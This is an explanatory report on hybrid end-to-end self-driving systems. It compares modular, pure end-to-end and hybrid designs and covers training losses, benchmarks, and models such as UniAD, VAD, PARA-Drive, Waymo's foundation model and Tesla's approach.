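# Hybrid end-to-end driving systems: learned encoders combined with explicit objects, lanes and signs

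## What are the routes from camera images to a driving decision?

A hybrid end-to-end driving system is a neural network that plans a car's path from sensor data and also outputs an explicit description of the lanes, signs, signals, and nearby objects and their speeds. Engineers train the whole network together so that they can use driving errors to adjust every part of it. A modular system instead uses separately built programs to find objects, predict their movements and plan around them. A pure end-to-end model plans a path from sensor data without needing an explicit description. All three designs have serious backers in 2026, who disagree about the value of the explicit description.

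A *structured scene* is an explicit, machine-readable record of objects, with their position, size, speed and class, plus lanes, signs and signals. A *trajectory* is the car's planned positions over the next few seconds, and the *planner* is the part of the system that outputs it. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes a trajectory as a list of points (x, y) on the ground, one for each future time step. A controller then converts the points into steering, throttle and brake. Some networks skip the trajectory and output steering directly. A practical reason against this, given in *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), is that different vehicles may need different control commands to follow the same trajectory.

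### One junction, three designs

Suppose a car approaches a junction with a green light. The car ahead is slowing, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb on the right is looking at her phone, and a sign forbids right turns. The navigation route, based on an old map, turns right here. A competent driver goes straight on, leaves room behind the car ahead, watches the pedestrian and lets the navigation system find another route.

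In a modular system, a perception program first turns the images into a structured scene. The scene might list a car 20 metres ahead moving at 5 metres per second, a pedestrian standing at the kerb, a green light and a no-right-turn sign. A prediction program then estimates where each moving object will be over the next few seconds. A planning program looks for a trajectory that does well under a cost function, usually written by hand, that penalises coming near a predicted position or breaking a rule. Because the scene includes the sign, turning right incurs a large penalty and the car goes straight. If the car had turned right, the engineers could check whether the sign was missing from the scene or the planner had mishandled it.

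The weakness is that the planner knows only what is on the list. An object detector typically outputs a box and a class label and discards the context, as *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) notes. The list above doesn't record that the pedestrian is looking at her phone, because it has no field for that. If the detector misses a sign, the planner has no way to recover it. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes a subtler problem with the training targets. Engineers usually tune a detector for average precision, which weights every road user equally, although the car about to cut in matters far more than the one parked across the street. A team can therefore improve its detector without improving the driving.

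In a pure end-to-end model, the *encoder*, the part that takes in raw sensor data, turns the images into *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns for itself. Many networks arrange the embeddings as *bird's-eye-view (BEV) features*, a map-like grid seen from above the car in which each cell holds numbers about one patch of road. The planner turns these numbers into a trajectory without an explicit list of objects, lanes and signs. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, the roadmap of an open-source driving project, describes such a model as having no traffic light or lane detection, with these factors only implicit in the features.

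At the junction, the network receives images that contain the sign, along with a navigation command to turn right. Whether it goes straight depends on what it has learned from drivers in similar conflicts. The pedestrian's phone may well influence the plan, since no one decided in advance that phones were irrelevant. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) mainly argued for this approach on the grounds that people choose intermediate targets such as lane detection for ease of interpretation, which does not guarantee the best driving. But if the car turns right, the engineers have a bad trajectory and many unlabelled numbers, and no direct way to tell whether the encoder missed the sign or the planner gave more weight to something else.

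The hybrid model starts with the same kind of encoder and passes embeddings to its planner, but it also has output branches that decode a structured scene. An embedding can therefore carry information about the phone to the planner, while the pedestrian also appears in the structured scene as an entry with a position and a speed. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents the company's robotaxi software as a design of this type.

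Unlike in a modular system, the plan in a hybrid need not be based on the list of objects, lanes and signs. The trajectory and the structured scene can be two outputs of shared features, so a hybrid could correctly report a "no right turn" sign and still turn right. In that case, the list allows a separate onboard component, a *validation layer*, to compare the two outputs and stop the manoeuvre before the car begins it.

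### Two meanings of "end-to-end"

Both the pure model and the hybrid are called "end-to-end", a term with two meanings. It can refer to a training method that adjusts every part of the network, back to the sensor input, to reduce the error in the final driving output. It can also refer to an architecture in which a single undivided network turns sensor data into driving output without readable intermediate outputs.

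*End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 250 papers, uses the first meaning. It defines an end-to-end system as a fully differentiable program that takes raw sensor data and produces a plan or control actions, and it points out that such a system need not be one black box. "Differentiable" means that one can compute how a small change in any internal number would change the output. Training can then work backwards from a bad trajectory to find which numbers to adjust and in which direction. This works across modules as well as within them, provided that the quantities passed between modules are differentiable. Hand-written steps, such as a rule that keeps some detections and discards others, usually block this backward calculation.

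Dragomir Anguelov, Waymo's head of AI foundations, made the same point in a March 2025 interview, introduced in TWIML AI's *Waymo's Foundation Model for Autonomous Driving with Dragomir Anguelov* (2025). Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes him: "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." Anguelov favoured a few large components and said that the field had not agreed on whether there should be only one.

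A network trained end to end may or may not also output objects and lanes, and one that produces such readable outputs was not necessarily trained end to end. Zeng and colleagues observed that several earlier networks produced interpretable detections and forecasts for a planner to use but received no feedback from it. Under the definitions here, those systems were modular, regardless of how much of them was learned.

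Networks trained with *auxiliary supervision* fall between these definitions. Engineers often train a network to detect things such as vehicles or signs as well as to drive well. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, an August 2026 survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues, distinguishes this from auxiliary interfaces, which are outputs that remain visible while the car drives. If engineers remove the sign detector after training, the network is a pure end-to-end model on the road because it no longer outputs signs, even though the detector shaped its embeddings.

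The word "hybrid" also has more than one meaning. In Autoware's roadmap, it means a learned driving model plus separate perception modules and a "safety guardian" that compares the two. In this report, it means one network, trained end to end, that outputs both driving decisions and perception results.

### How the networks learn, and how researchers test them

Most research on end-to-end driving relies on *imitation learning*, in which engineers record human driving and train the network to reproduce it. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, training minimises the average of a loss ℓ(π(s), a) over the recordings, where s is a situation, a is what the human did in it, and π(s) is what the network would do. Recordings are plentiful, and engineers do not have to define good driving.

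A well-known flaw of this method is that the recordings mostly show situations that competent drivers get into. When the network drifts slightly off course, it enters a situation that its training hardly covered, makes a larger error, and drifts further. To counter this, Bojarski and colleagues added images from side-mounted cameras and artificially shifted images, each paired with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds.

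A network trained by imitation can also learn the wrong cause. Bansal and colleagues describe how a network that receives the car's own past positions may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down, because in the recordings the human driver has always begun to slow by then. When the network is driving, nothing prompts it to start slowing down, so the car runs the sign. To prevent this, they withheld the past positions in half of the training examples.

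In *reinforcement learning*, the network learns by trial and error instead of from recorded driving. It acts, receives a reward for progress or a penalty for a collision, and adjusts. Since it has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad, nearly all of this training happens in simulation. In 2023 Chen and colleagues knew of no end-to-end result from reinforcement learning that could compete with imitation. They suspected that rewards give too weak a signal to train a large encoder. In the successful examples they list, researchers first trained the encoder on auxiliary tasks such as labelling image regions, then froze it and used rewards to train only a small network on top. By December 2025 Waymo was describing reinforcement learning in simulation as a regular part of training its driving model.

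Tests differ in a similar way. *Open-loop evaluation* scores a plan against a recording, often by the average distance between the planned and recorded positions. *Closed-loop evaluation* lets the plan move the car and change what happens next. If the human in the recording drove past the pedestrian at the junction, a network that slows for her gets a worse open-loop distance score. Open-loop evaluation also cannot reveal drift, because each recorded image shows the view from the human's position, regardless of what the network did.

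Five benchmarks recur in the research:

- **nuScenes** is a set of real recorded drives with camera, lidar and radar data, made for tasks such as object detection and later borrowed for open-loop planning. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), about 75% of its scenarios involve trivial straight driving, and a small network with no sensor view of the road at all, only the car's own motion, reached state-of-the-art distance scores on it.
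- **NAVSIM v1** was the response. The planner sees real sensor data once and commits to a four-second trajectory, which a simple simulation then plays out among road users who follow their own course regardless. The test set leaves out scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and heading.
- **NAVSIM v2** widens the scoring to matters such as traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, and has two test sets, navtest and navhard, as *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) sets out.
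- **Bench2Drive** is a closed-loop test in CARLA, a simulator with computer-drawn streets, and supplies standard training data along with a range of interactive scenarios.
- **HUGSIM** is also closed-loop, but rebuilds its scenes from real camera images with 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that models a place as a cloud of soft coloured blobs which a computer can redraw from a new viewpoint. The surrounding vehicles react to the car under test.

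Scores from these tests cannot be converted into one another. Guan and colleagues treat good scores on nuScenes (for distance), NAVSIM and Bench2Drive as separate claims. They regard NAVSIM as a useful proxy that cannot replace interactive testing, and Bench2Drive as more informative about driving behaviour but limited to CARLA's artificial world. The same caution applies to most comparisons between hybrid and pure models.

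### From ALVINN to the commercial fleets

The pure end-to-end model is the older of the two learned designs. Chen and colleagues trace it to ALVINN, a 1988 network at Carnegie Mellon University with 29 hidden units that took a 30-by-32 camera image and laser range readings and output a direction of travel. Pomerleau reports in *ALVINN* that it steered a converted van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Half an hour of training had matched what took the university's conventional vision groups many months of tuning, and he concluded that "the data, not the programmer, determines the salient image features". At a fork, the output could swing back and forth between the branches. Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA revived the idea in 2016, using about 72 hours of driving data and the steering angle as the only training signal. The first layers of their network came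 to respond to the outline of the road, though nobody had labelled one. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017) calls this network PilotNet, the name now used. On a typical drive in New Jersey it steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. Both systems were limited to following roads and could not have dealt with the junction above.

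ChauffeurNet, from Waymo, was a learned planner that took explicit structure as input instead of camera images. A perception system drew the scene from above, with boxes for vehicles and shaded lanes for traffic lights, and the network planned from the drawing. When it was trained by pure imitation on 30 million examples, about 60 days of continual driving, the car would still get stuck behind or hit a vehicle parked in a narrow street. Bansal and colleagues had to add artificial disturbances and explicit penalties for collisions, both of which were easy to produce with the drawn scene. Zeng and colleagues, at Uber, then combined explicit structure with learning directly from sensor data. Their network takes lidar data and a detailed map and splits into two branches. One detects vehicles and predicts their paths, and the other produces a grid of costs over space and time, from which the system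 picks the lowest-cost trajectory. The training loss is L = L_perception + β·L_planning, where β sets the weight of the planning term. The perception term was included partly to speed up learning, because a single human trajectory covers only a small part of the grid and provides little information about the rest. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, which extended the idea to tracking, mapping, motion forecasting and the prediction of occupied space, all from cameras. Its modules exchange learned embeddings instead of boxes, and its planner comes last.

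Industry moved in the same direction, at least in how it trains its systems. Understanding AI reported in December 2025 that Tesla had scrapped its modular code a couple of years earlier and that Wayve had built its business on a single network for the whole driving task. It also reported that Waymo had just disclosed that a model trained end to end controls its commercial fleet. The slide deck *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) still shows objects and embeddings passing side by side from Waymo's encoder to the planning component. Autoware 2.0.0, however, still uses a rule-based modular system by default.

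### What structure costs and what it buys

Because end-to-end training is so widespread, Guan and colleagues argue, having intermediate representations no longer distinguishes the important designs. To them, the important question is whether those representations are "learned, supervised, and evaluated" in ways that support safe planning. This is a good test of a detector, and it explains why average precision alone is a poor guide. But it covers only the effect of structure on the trajectory. Waymo names three other uses for a structured scene: checking plans while the car drives, running realistic simulations efficiently at very large scale, and giving verifiable feedback for evaluation and reinforcement learning. A hybrid might therefore be worth building even if its objects and lanes did not improve the plan itself.

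However, Guan and colleagues warn that a scene reduced to objects and lines may miss road texture, small obstacles and things outside the expected categories, and that dense BEV features can inherit the limits of the labels used to train them. "There's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer," Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI. A hybrid system passes this richness to the planner as embeddings, but a program that reads only the structured scene still can't use it. For example, if the object list has no entry for a phone, a validation layer that relies on the list cannot reject a plan for assuming that a pedestrian looking at a phone will look up.

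## How can one network use both learned features and explicit objects, lanes and signs?

In most published hybrid models, an encoder builds one shared set of embeddings, and several smaller networks, called *heads*, each decode something different from it, such as vehicles, lanes or a trajectory. Training adjusts the encoder to suit all the heads at once. The designs differ mostly in how much of the decoded scene reaches the planner.

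### From camera images to shared features

The encoder first turns each camera image into a coarse grid of embeddings, one for each patch of the image. Planning requires positions on the road, so many networks then convert these embeddings into bird's-eye-view (BEV) features. In *VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a hybrid model that uses only cameras, the BEV grid has 200 by 200 cells and covers an area 60 metres long and 30 metres wide. Each cell holds 256 numbers about a patch of road roughly 30 by 15 centimetres.

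To fill the cells, the network uses *attention*, a kind of weighted average. Each cell has a *query*, a list of numbers learned in training that determines what the network collects for that cell. The network compares the query with the image patches and converts the results into weights α_i that add up to 1. It then computes Σ α_i v_i, where v_i is the content of patch i, so the patches that match best contribute most. The cameras' known positions on the car narrow down which patches could show a given piece of road. VAD also uses the previous two seconds of images, which helps it estimate how fast things are moving.

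Most of a road scene is empty space, but a dense bird's-eye-view grid uses as many numbers for a patch of empty road as for a cyclist. *DriveTransformer* (Jia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the grid with queries for objects, lanes and the plan, which collect information directly from the image features. The network also stores these queries as its memory of earlier frames, which takes far less computation than storing old grids.

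### How a query becomes an object

The same mechanism produces the list of objects. VAD has 300 agent queries, where an *agent* is anything that might move, such as a vehicle or a pedestrian. Each query collects information from a few places on the BEV grid and becomes 256 numbers describing one possible object. A small network decodes these numbers into a position, size, direction and class, with a confidence score. Few scenes contain 300 road users, so most entries get a low score, and a program reading the list can ignore them.

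The training data labels the real objects in a scene, perhaps twelve of them, but doesn't specify which of the 300 queries should describe each one. The usual solution is *bipartite matching*. The training program scores every pairing of a query with a label by how much they differ in position and class, then chooses the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total score. Suppose query A places its object 1 metre from the labelled car and 4 metres from the labelled pedestrian, while query B places its object 2 metres from the car and 10 metres from the pedestrian. Matching the car to A, the nearest query, would leave B with the pedestrian, for a total of 11. The best assignment matches A to the pedestrian and B to the car, for a total of 6.

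Training then pushes each matched query towards its label and all the others towards "no object". Since only one query can match the pedestrian, the network learns not to list her twice. Many older detectors produced several overlapping boxes and relied on a hand-written step to delete the duplicates, but such steps block end-to-end training. The matching is not differentiable either, but it doesn't block training because it only decides which label to compare with which output.

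An object also has to keep its identity from one frame to the next. UniAD, the planning-oriented model from Hu and colleagues, does this with track queries. Once a query has detected a pedestrian, it carries over to later frames and stays assigned to that pedestrian's label, while new queries detect objects that have just appeared. The network can then forecast where each object will go. VAD predicts several possible paths per object, each with a probability, and in training it corrects only the path that ends closest to where the object actually ended up. The other paths can therefore represent different intentions, such as waiting and crossing.

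### Lanes, signs and the links between them

Boxes describe lanes poorly, so VAD represents up to 100 map elements as sequences of 20 (x, y) points. It classifies each sequence as a lane divider, a road boundary or a pedestrian crossing. Training reduces the distance between predicted and labelled points. *Fine-Grained Representation for Lane Topology Reasoning* (2025) gives every key point on a lane its own query. By contrast, *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024), a hybrid from NVIDIA, represents its map as a grid and estimates how likely each cell is to contain a boundary, a divider, a crossing or drivable road. The grid shows where the road is, but it doesn't record which lane leads into which.

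Many research hybrids, including the main version of VAD, leave out road signs and traffic signals. For tests in simulation, Jiang and colleagues added a branch to VAD that classifies the traffic light from a crop of the front camera image, but they left road signs and speed limits to future work. One reason for the omission is that public datasets rarely label signs and signals in a structured form, although 59% of the training scenes in nuScenes contain at least one, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*.

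Zhang and colleagues represent each sign or light as a class and a single point in three dimensions. To make the labels, they take a box around the sign in the front camera image and estimate its distance using a depth-estimation model and lidar data. The driving network learns to output the same points. Its training loss has one term for the error in position and another for the error in class. The class term is a *focal loss*, which gives less weight to examples the network already gets right. This matters because almost every cell of the grid contains no sign. When the researchers added signs as one more class in an existing output, the empty cells dominated training and driving scores fell slightly.

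A car needs to know which signs and lights apply to its lane, as well as their classes and positions. Suppose a left-turn lane with its own red light runs beside the car's lane at the junction in the previous section. The car couldn't determine from a list of one red light and one green light whether it may go. OpenLane-V2, a dataset for this problem, therefore also labels which signs and lights apply to which lanes. According to *Unified Modeling of Lane and Lane Topology for Driving Scene Reasoning* (2026), it has two sets of 1,000 scenes each, one built on nuScenes and the other on a similar dataset called Argoverse 2. Each scene has lane centrelines and traffic elements, and each element belongs to one of four light states or nine sign categories.

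The links take the form of two *adjacency matrices*, tables that contain only zeros and ones. The first is M × M, with a 1 in row i and column j if a car can validly drive from lane i into lane j. The second is M × N, with a 1 if traffic element j governs lane i. For the two lanes that approach the junction, the relevant entries are:

| | Road ahead | Street on left | Street on right | Green light | Red light | No-right-turn sign |
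|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's lane | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left-turn lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first three columns come from the lane-to-lane matrix and the last three from the lane-to-sign matrix. The top row is enough to conclude that the car may go straight on but not turn right. A small network can predict each lane-to-sign entry by taking the features of one lane and one sign and estimating whether they belong together. *ImagineMap* (2024) describes a head of this type, also trained with a focal loss, which suits a table that is mostly zeros.

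However, a system can score well on lane connectivity in OpenLane-V2 just by linking lanes whose ends meet. The dataset includes centrelines through the middle of each junction, so connected lanes always touch. *Is Endpoint Matching All You Need for Lane Topology Reasoning?* (2026) tested this rule at junctions and found that it reached 92.8–96.5% of the best score possible with the detected lanes, about as good as the learned heads. When the researchers removed the centrelines inside junctions and linked each entry lane directly to the exits it can reach, the rule's score fell to 0.3–0.4%. Painted lane lines often stop at the edge of a junction, so this harder version is closer to what a car's cameras see.

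Unusually, Zhang and colleagues pass these links to a planner through an English sentence. Their system finds the car's current lane, keeps only the entries for that lane, and turns them into the sentence. The sentence might describe a lane that is controlled by a green light and a no-right-turn sign and connects to one lane straight ahead. A pretrained language model converts the sentence into embeddings, which the planner receives together with the BEV features. Engineers can still read and edit the text that produced the embeddings.

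### One loss for all the tasks

A single training loss ties the heads together:

L = L_plan + Σ_k λ_k L_aux,k

L_plan measures the error in the trajectory, usually its distance from the human driver's trajectory. Each L_aux,k measures the error in one auxiliary task, such as detecting vehicles or locating signs, and λ_k is that task's weight. Zhang and colleagues include a term for signs in this sum, with the same weight as the other auxiliary tasks.

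Suppose the planned trajectory passes too close to the pedestrian. Training works out how L_plan would change with each number inside the planner, then with each embedding z that the planner received, and finally with each weight θ in the encoder that produced z. The auxiliary errors arrive at the same embeddings from the other heads. If the heads all read z directly, the total effect on an encoder weight is

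∂L/∂θ = (∂L_plan/∂z + Σ_k λ_k ∂L_aux,k/∂z) · ∂z/∂θ

and training moves θ in the direction that lowers L. The plan's error can therefore teach the encoder to record that the pedestrian is looking at her phone, even if no label mentions phones. The detection error meanwhile keeps her position and speed easy to decode.

The tasks can also conflict. For example, raising one encoder weight might lower the planning loss at a rate of 2 but raise the sign loss at a rate of 5. If λ for signs is 0.1, the combined rate is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so training raises the weight. If λ is 1, the combined rate is −2 + 5 = +3, so training lowers the weight even though this raises the planning loss. Hu and colleagues worried about this problem, known as negative transfer, but saw little of it in UniAD's perception. When they trained all five tasks together instead of one alone, the tracking score rose from 0.348 to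 0.358 and the lane score fell from 0.305 to 0.302. However, they trained in two stages because this was more stable, with six passes through the data for perception and then twenty for the whole network.

VAD also uses the explicit scene to define the training loss for the plan. It compares the planned trajectory with the network's predicted vehicle paths and road edges. The loss penalises a plan that comes within 1.5 metres of another road user sideways or 3 metres lengthways. At 1 metre sideways, for example, that part of the penalty is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The loss also penalises a plan that comes within 1 metre of the road boundary or heads in a different direction from the lane. VAD applies these penalties only during training, so they influence what the planner learns but do not constrain its plans when the car is driving. They also depend on the network's own predictions, so a vehicle that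 it fails to detect adds nothing to the penalty.

### How UniAD, VAD and PARA-Drive connect the scene to the planner

UniAD runs its modules in sequence. The forecasting module uses the embeddings from tracking and mapping to predict how each road user will move, and another module then predicts which parts of the BEV grid will be occupied. A query for the car itself passes through tracking and forecasting along with the queries for other road users. The planner combines this query with the navigation command, collects more information from the BEV grid and outputs a trajectory. A final step, used only when driving, shifts the trajectory away from cells predicted to be occupied.

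VAD's planner uses a narrower set of inputs. Its query for the car collects information first from the agent queries and then from the map queries, using the decoded positions to determine where each agent and map element is relative to the car. A small network turns the result and the navigation command into a trajectory. The planner never reads the BEV grid directly, so debris on the road can affect the plan only if an agent or map query has picked it up.

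In PARA-Drive, the heads for mapping, forecasting, occupancy and planning work in parallel, and each reads the BEV grid directly. The planner receives the grid and information about the car, such as its navigation command, but nothing from the other heads. After training, engineers can switch off the other heads or run them less often, using them only for safety checks or a passenger display. With them off, the system ran 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. In VAD-Tiny, a small version of VAD, the planner by contrast depends on queries from the agent and map modules, so those modules have to run, even though they take about 35% of the running time and the planner takes under 6%.

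Weng and colleagues arrived at the parallel design by cutting connections in UniAD. They removed the link from mapping to forecasting because the early lane embeddings were noisy. They also removed the final step that shifts the trajectory, because it tended to produce zigzags near several objects. The average distance from the human trajectory fell from 0.83 to 0.53 metres and the collision rate from 0.40% to 0.13%. Adding or removing other links brought no clear further gain. This is good evidence that a well-trained BEV grid can give a planner the information it needs. The result for the final step is less clear, because Hu and colleagues had found that the same step reduced collisions three seconds ahead from 1.39% to 1.05%. The teams counted collisions differently. Weng and colleagues included pedestrians, for instance, and accounted for the car's heading.

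Differences in scoring also affect the comparison between UniAD and VAD. Jiang and colleagues reported an average error of 0.72 metres for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD, but when Weng and colleagues scored both in the same way, the figures were 0.91 and 0.95, and UniAD had fewer collisions. Jiang and colleagues' comparison of two versions of VAD is a better test of lanes as point sequences. The version that drew its map as a picture had a collision rate of 0.39%. The version that used point sequences, without the penalties for road edges and lane direction, had a rate of 0.26%, although its distance error was slightly higher, at 0.77 metres compared with 0.74. All these results come from open-loop tests on nuScenes. *DriveTransformer* argues that such tests cannot show PARA-Drive's real planning ability, and Weng and colleagues acknowledged the need for closed-loop experiments.

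### What the planner can lose

Hybrid systems rely on the structured scene to different degrees. Engineers may use it only as a training target, have the network output it alongside the embeddings while the car drives, or make it the planner's only input. This choice determines what information is lost and to whom.

When structure is only a training target, as in PARA-Drive with its other heads switched off, the planner keeps the full embeddings but engineers lose the readable record. The embeddings keep whatever helps with the training targets, so an image detail that affects neither the labels nor the recorded driving may disappear. Guan and colleagues note that this approach simplifies deployment, since outputs still produced on the road can add delay and need their own calibration.

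When the network outputs a list of what is in the scene alongside the embeddings, the planner can use details the list omits, such as the phone, and can even cope with mistakes in the list. Hu and colleagues report cases in which UniAD's trajectory stayed reasonable even when its tracker missed an object or got its direction badly wrong. This is useful on the road, but an engineer who reads the list afterwards may not find the reason for the plan.

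Making the structured scene the planner's only input removes this ambiguity. ChauffeurNet, the Waymo planner that worked from a drawn scene, takes this approach. Engineers can save the scene, delete the pedestrian and rerun the planner to see whether the plan changes, knowing that the planner had no other information about her. The drawback is that the planner cannot respond to anything the scene leaves out.

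A structured scene contains far fewer numbers than the camera images it is built from. Suppose, for illustration, that a scene has 100 objects with 10 numbers each and 200 lanes with 20 two-dimensional points each, or 1,000 + 8,000 = 9,000 numbers in total. If the car has eight 5-megapixel cameras with three colour values per pixel, each set of images contains 120 million values, about 13,000 times as many. This ratio greatly overstates the loss of useful information, since most of the values are redundant. Neighbouring pixels in a patch of sky, for example, hardly differ. Still, 10 numbers per object are too few to record much about posture or gaze.

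Embeddings fall between these extremes. VAD's six input images contain about 16.6 million colour values, its BEV grid contains 200 × 200 × 256 (about 10.2 million) numbers, and its 300 agent queries contain about 77,000. Each agent query has 256 numbers for one object, compared with around ten in a typical list entry, and training determines how the network uses them.

Weng and colleagues tested how much this extra room helps by replacing the planner's BEV grid with one other input at a time. With only the boxes from the forecasting head, the planner's average error was 1.10 metres and its collision rate was 0.97%. With the embeddings from the same head, the figures were 0.54 metres and 0.14%, almost the same as with the BEV grid. Replacing the drawn map with map embeddings also reduced the error, from 1.59 to 0.58 metres.

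The experiment favours embeddings, but it probably overstates how much a planner loses by using a good structured scene instead. The planner with boxes had no lanes and the planner with the drawn map had no vehicles, whereas embeddings from the shared grid could carry some information about both. Weng and colleagues did not test a planner that received boxes, lanes and signs together.

### Waymo's design

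Waymo, whose planning component receives both embeddings and a structured scene, calls its design the Waymo Foundation Model and divides it into three components:

- **The sensor fusion encoder** combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects, semantic attributes and embeddings. It is the fast part of the system. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov gave Understanding AI the example of something appearing from behind a parked car, where milliseconds matter.
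- **The driving VLM** is a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned it on driving data so that it could handle rare situations. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the lanes may be physically clear and a list of objects and lanes may give no reason to stop. The VLM can signal that the car should take another route or turn around.
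- **The world decoder** receives the outputs of both encoders. It predicts what other road users will do, produces high-definition maps, generates the car's trajectory and outputs signals for checking that trajectory.

Waymo describes embeddings as a "rich interface" between the components. It calls the structured scene "materialized" representations, meaning objects, their attributes and elements of the *roadgraph*, the network of lanes and other road features. According to Tsui's slide, the model also takes in text prompts and the vehicle's own history. Neither source gives the number of objects, the fields in each entry or the weights in the loss, so outsiders cannot tell how much the decoder relies on the objects and how much on the embeddings.

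EMMA, an earlier Waymo research model built on Gemini, used a single network to produce trajectories, objects and road elements directly from camera images. But its spatial reasoning was weak and it needed a lot of computation. Dolgov told Understanding AI that such a design was "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale". Understanding AI argued that the companies differed less than they claimed, and that without the sensor fusion encoder, Waymo's model would be very similar to Tesla's and Wayve's.

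Waymo has not explained in detail how it represents each object, but a paper by its researchers offers one possibility. *MoST* (Mu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that predicts how other road users will move. The researchers wanted to retain information that boxes lose, such as a pedestrian's posture and gaze, the condition of the road surface, and obstacles outside the detector's categories. Their method divides the scene into pieces and learns one vector for each piece:

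1. It divides the lidar points into three groups. Ground points go into tiles of 10 by 10 metres, and points inside a detected box belong to that vehicle or person. The method clusters whatever is left into "open-set" objects, which need no category. A mattress on the road would become one of these.
2. It finds the camera pixels that correspond to each lidar point and looks up their features, which come from an image model trained on a very large collection of pictures.
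3. For each piece of the scene, it averages the image features and combines them with the piece's shape, its box and the time of each observation.
4. It applies attention across the 11 frames of the last second and across all the pieces, then averages over time. The result is a single vector for each piece, and a few hundred vectors for the whole scene.

The prediction network receives these vectors together with the explicit positions, speeds, lanes and traffic signals. Training adjusts both the prediction network and the module that builds the vectors, so prediction errors determine what the vectors contain. Adding the vectors to the explicit scene improved a standard accuracy score by 6.6% and reduced the average error in predicted positions by 10.3%. Mu and colleagues found that the network remained accurate when the boxes were imperfect and parts of the road map were missing. However,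 they tested predictions of other road users' movements, not how the car drives.

Understanding AI suspects that the "objects, sensor embeddings" in Waymo's diagram refer to a system like MoST, though Waymo has not confirmed this. The inference is plausible because MoST came from Waymo and combines objects with learned vectors in much the way the diagram suggests. But the diagram would also fit other designs, including one like VAD's, which uses queries to find objects and does not use lidar clusters.

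The full-size models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains large *teacher* models and *distils* them into smaller *student* models. Distillation generally means training the small network to reproduce the large one's outputs. The student can often do better than a network of the same size trained only on the original data, because the teacher's outputs contain more information than a single recorded trajectory. Waymo makes separate teachers and students for driving, simulation and its Critic, a system that grades driving. The student that drives the car has the same structure as the foundation model, and a separate validation layer checks the trajectories it generates.

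## Why leave the explicit objects out, and can they be read back from the network?

Tesla and Wayve argue that hand-defined descriptions of the road are a poor basis for driving. This argument is strong against modular systems but weaker against hybrids, whose planners receive embeddings as well as explicit objects. Tesla adds that its engineers can still read objects back from the network when they want to. Engineers can often decode objects from a network's embeddings, but this doesn't show whether the network used those objects to choose its path.

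### Tesla's case against hand-defined interfaces

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, gave the company's reasons in a February 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*. Tesla's network takes in video from eight cameras, navigation instructions, audio, and the car's speed and steering, and outputs the next driving action. Elluswamy's main objection to separate perception, prediction and planning programs is that they have "very leaky abstractions". In software, an abstraction lets one program use another without the details of how it works, and it leaks when the first program needs those details anyway.

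Uncertainty is one such detail. Suppose a detector gives a 40% chance that a shape between two parked cars is a child. If the interface passes on only detections above 50%, the planner receives no object there, although a 40% chance is ample reason to slow down. Engineers could add a confidence field, but the planner might also need the cause of the doubt, such as glare, distance or a blocked view. Elluswamy argues that perception and planning are too tightly coupled for engineers to separate them cleanly.

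Elluswamy gives the example of a puddle in the car's lane, which the car could avoid by briefly entering the oncoming lane. A rule to avoid puddles would then conflict with a rule against entering the oncoming lane. Which rule should take priority depends on whether a car is coming and, if none is visible, on whether the view is good enough to be sure. In a 2025 post, reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he called such choices "mini-trolley problems", after the thought experiment about choosing between two harms. He wrote that by training on human driving, robots "learn values that are aligned with what humans value".

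Another of Elluswamy's examples is a video of a Tesla waiting for chickens to cross the road, including a straggler. In a second video, the car backs up and drives around geese standing on the road. He says that the birds' legs show whether they mean to cross, and that a system with explicit perception would need a "chicken leg detector". The car behaves sensibly in both videos, but they don't show that it relied on the legs. An object list with positions and speeds would also have distinguished the walking chickens from the stationary geese, if the detector had recognised the birds at all.

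His other two reasons are about engineering. A car has to respond in time however crowded the street is, and he says response times are much easier to control with neural networks. He also says Tesla is on "the right side of the bitter lesson", the observation that simple methods which improve with more data and computing power tend to beat hand-engineered ones.

Most of these arguments apply to modular systems but have little force against hybrids. UniAD passes embeddings between its modules and learns from human driving, so it doesn't depend on a hand-written trade-off between puddles and oncoming lanes. VAD processes 300 agent queries whether the street is empty or full, so its response time should be predictable too. The scaling argument is a stronger objection to hybrids, because each explicit output needs labels, and a larger fleet doesn't automatically provide them.

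### The cost of labels and the move to new cities

Elluswamy roughly estimates that Tesla's fleet can produce 500 years of driving data every day. The company collects only the unusual parts, such as encounters with school buses or fire engines. Each recording shows what the driver did, which serves as the training target, but a person or another program has to label the objects in view and the signs that apply to each lane.

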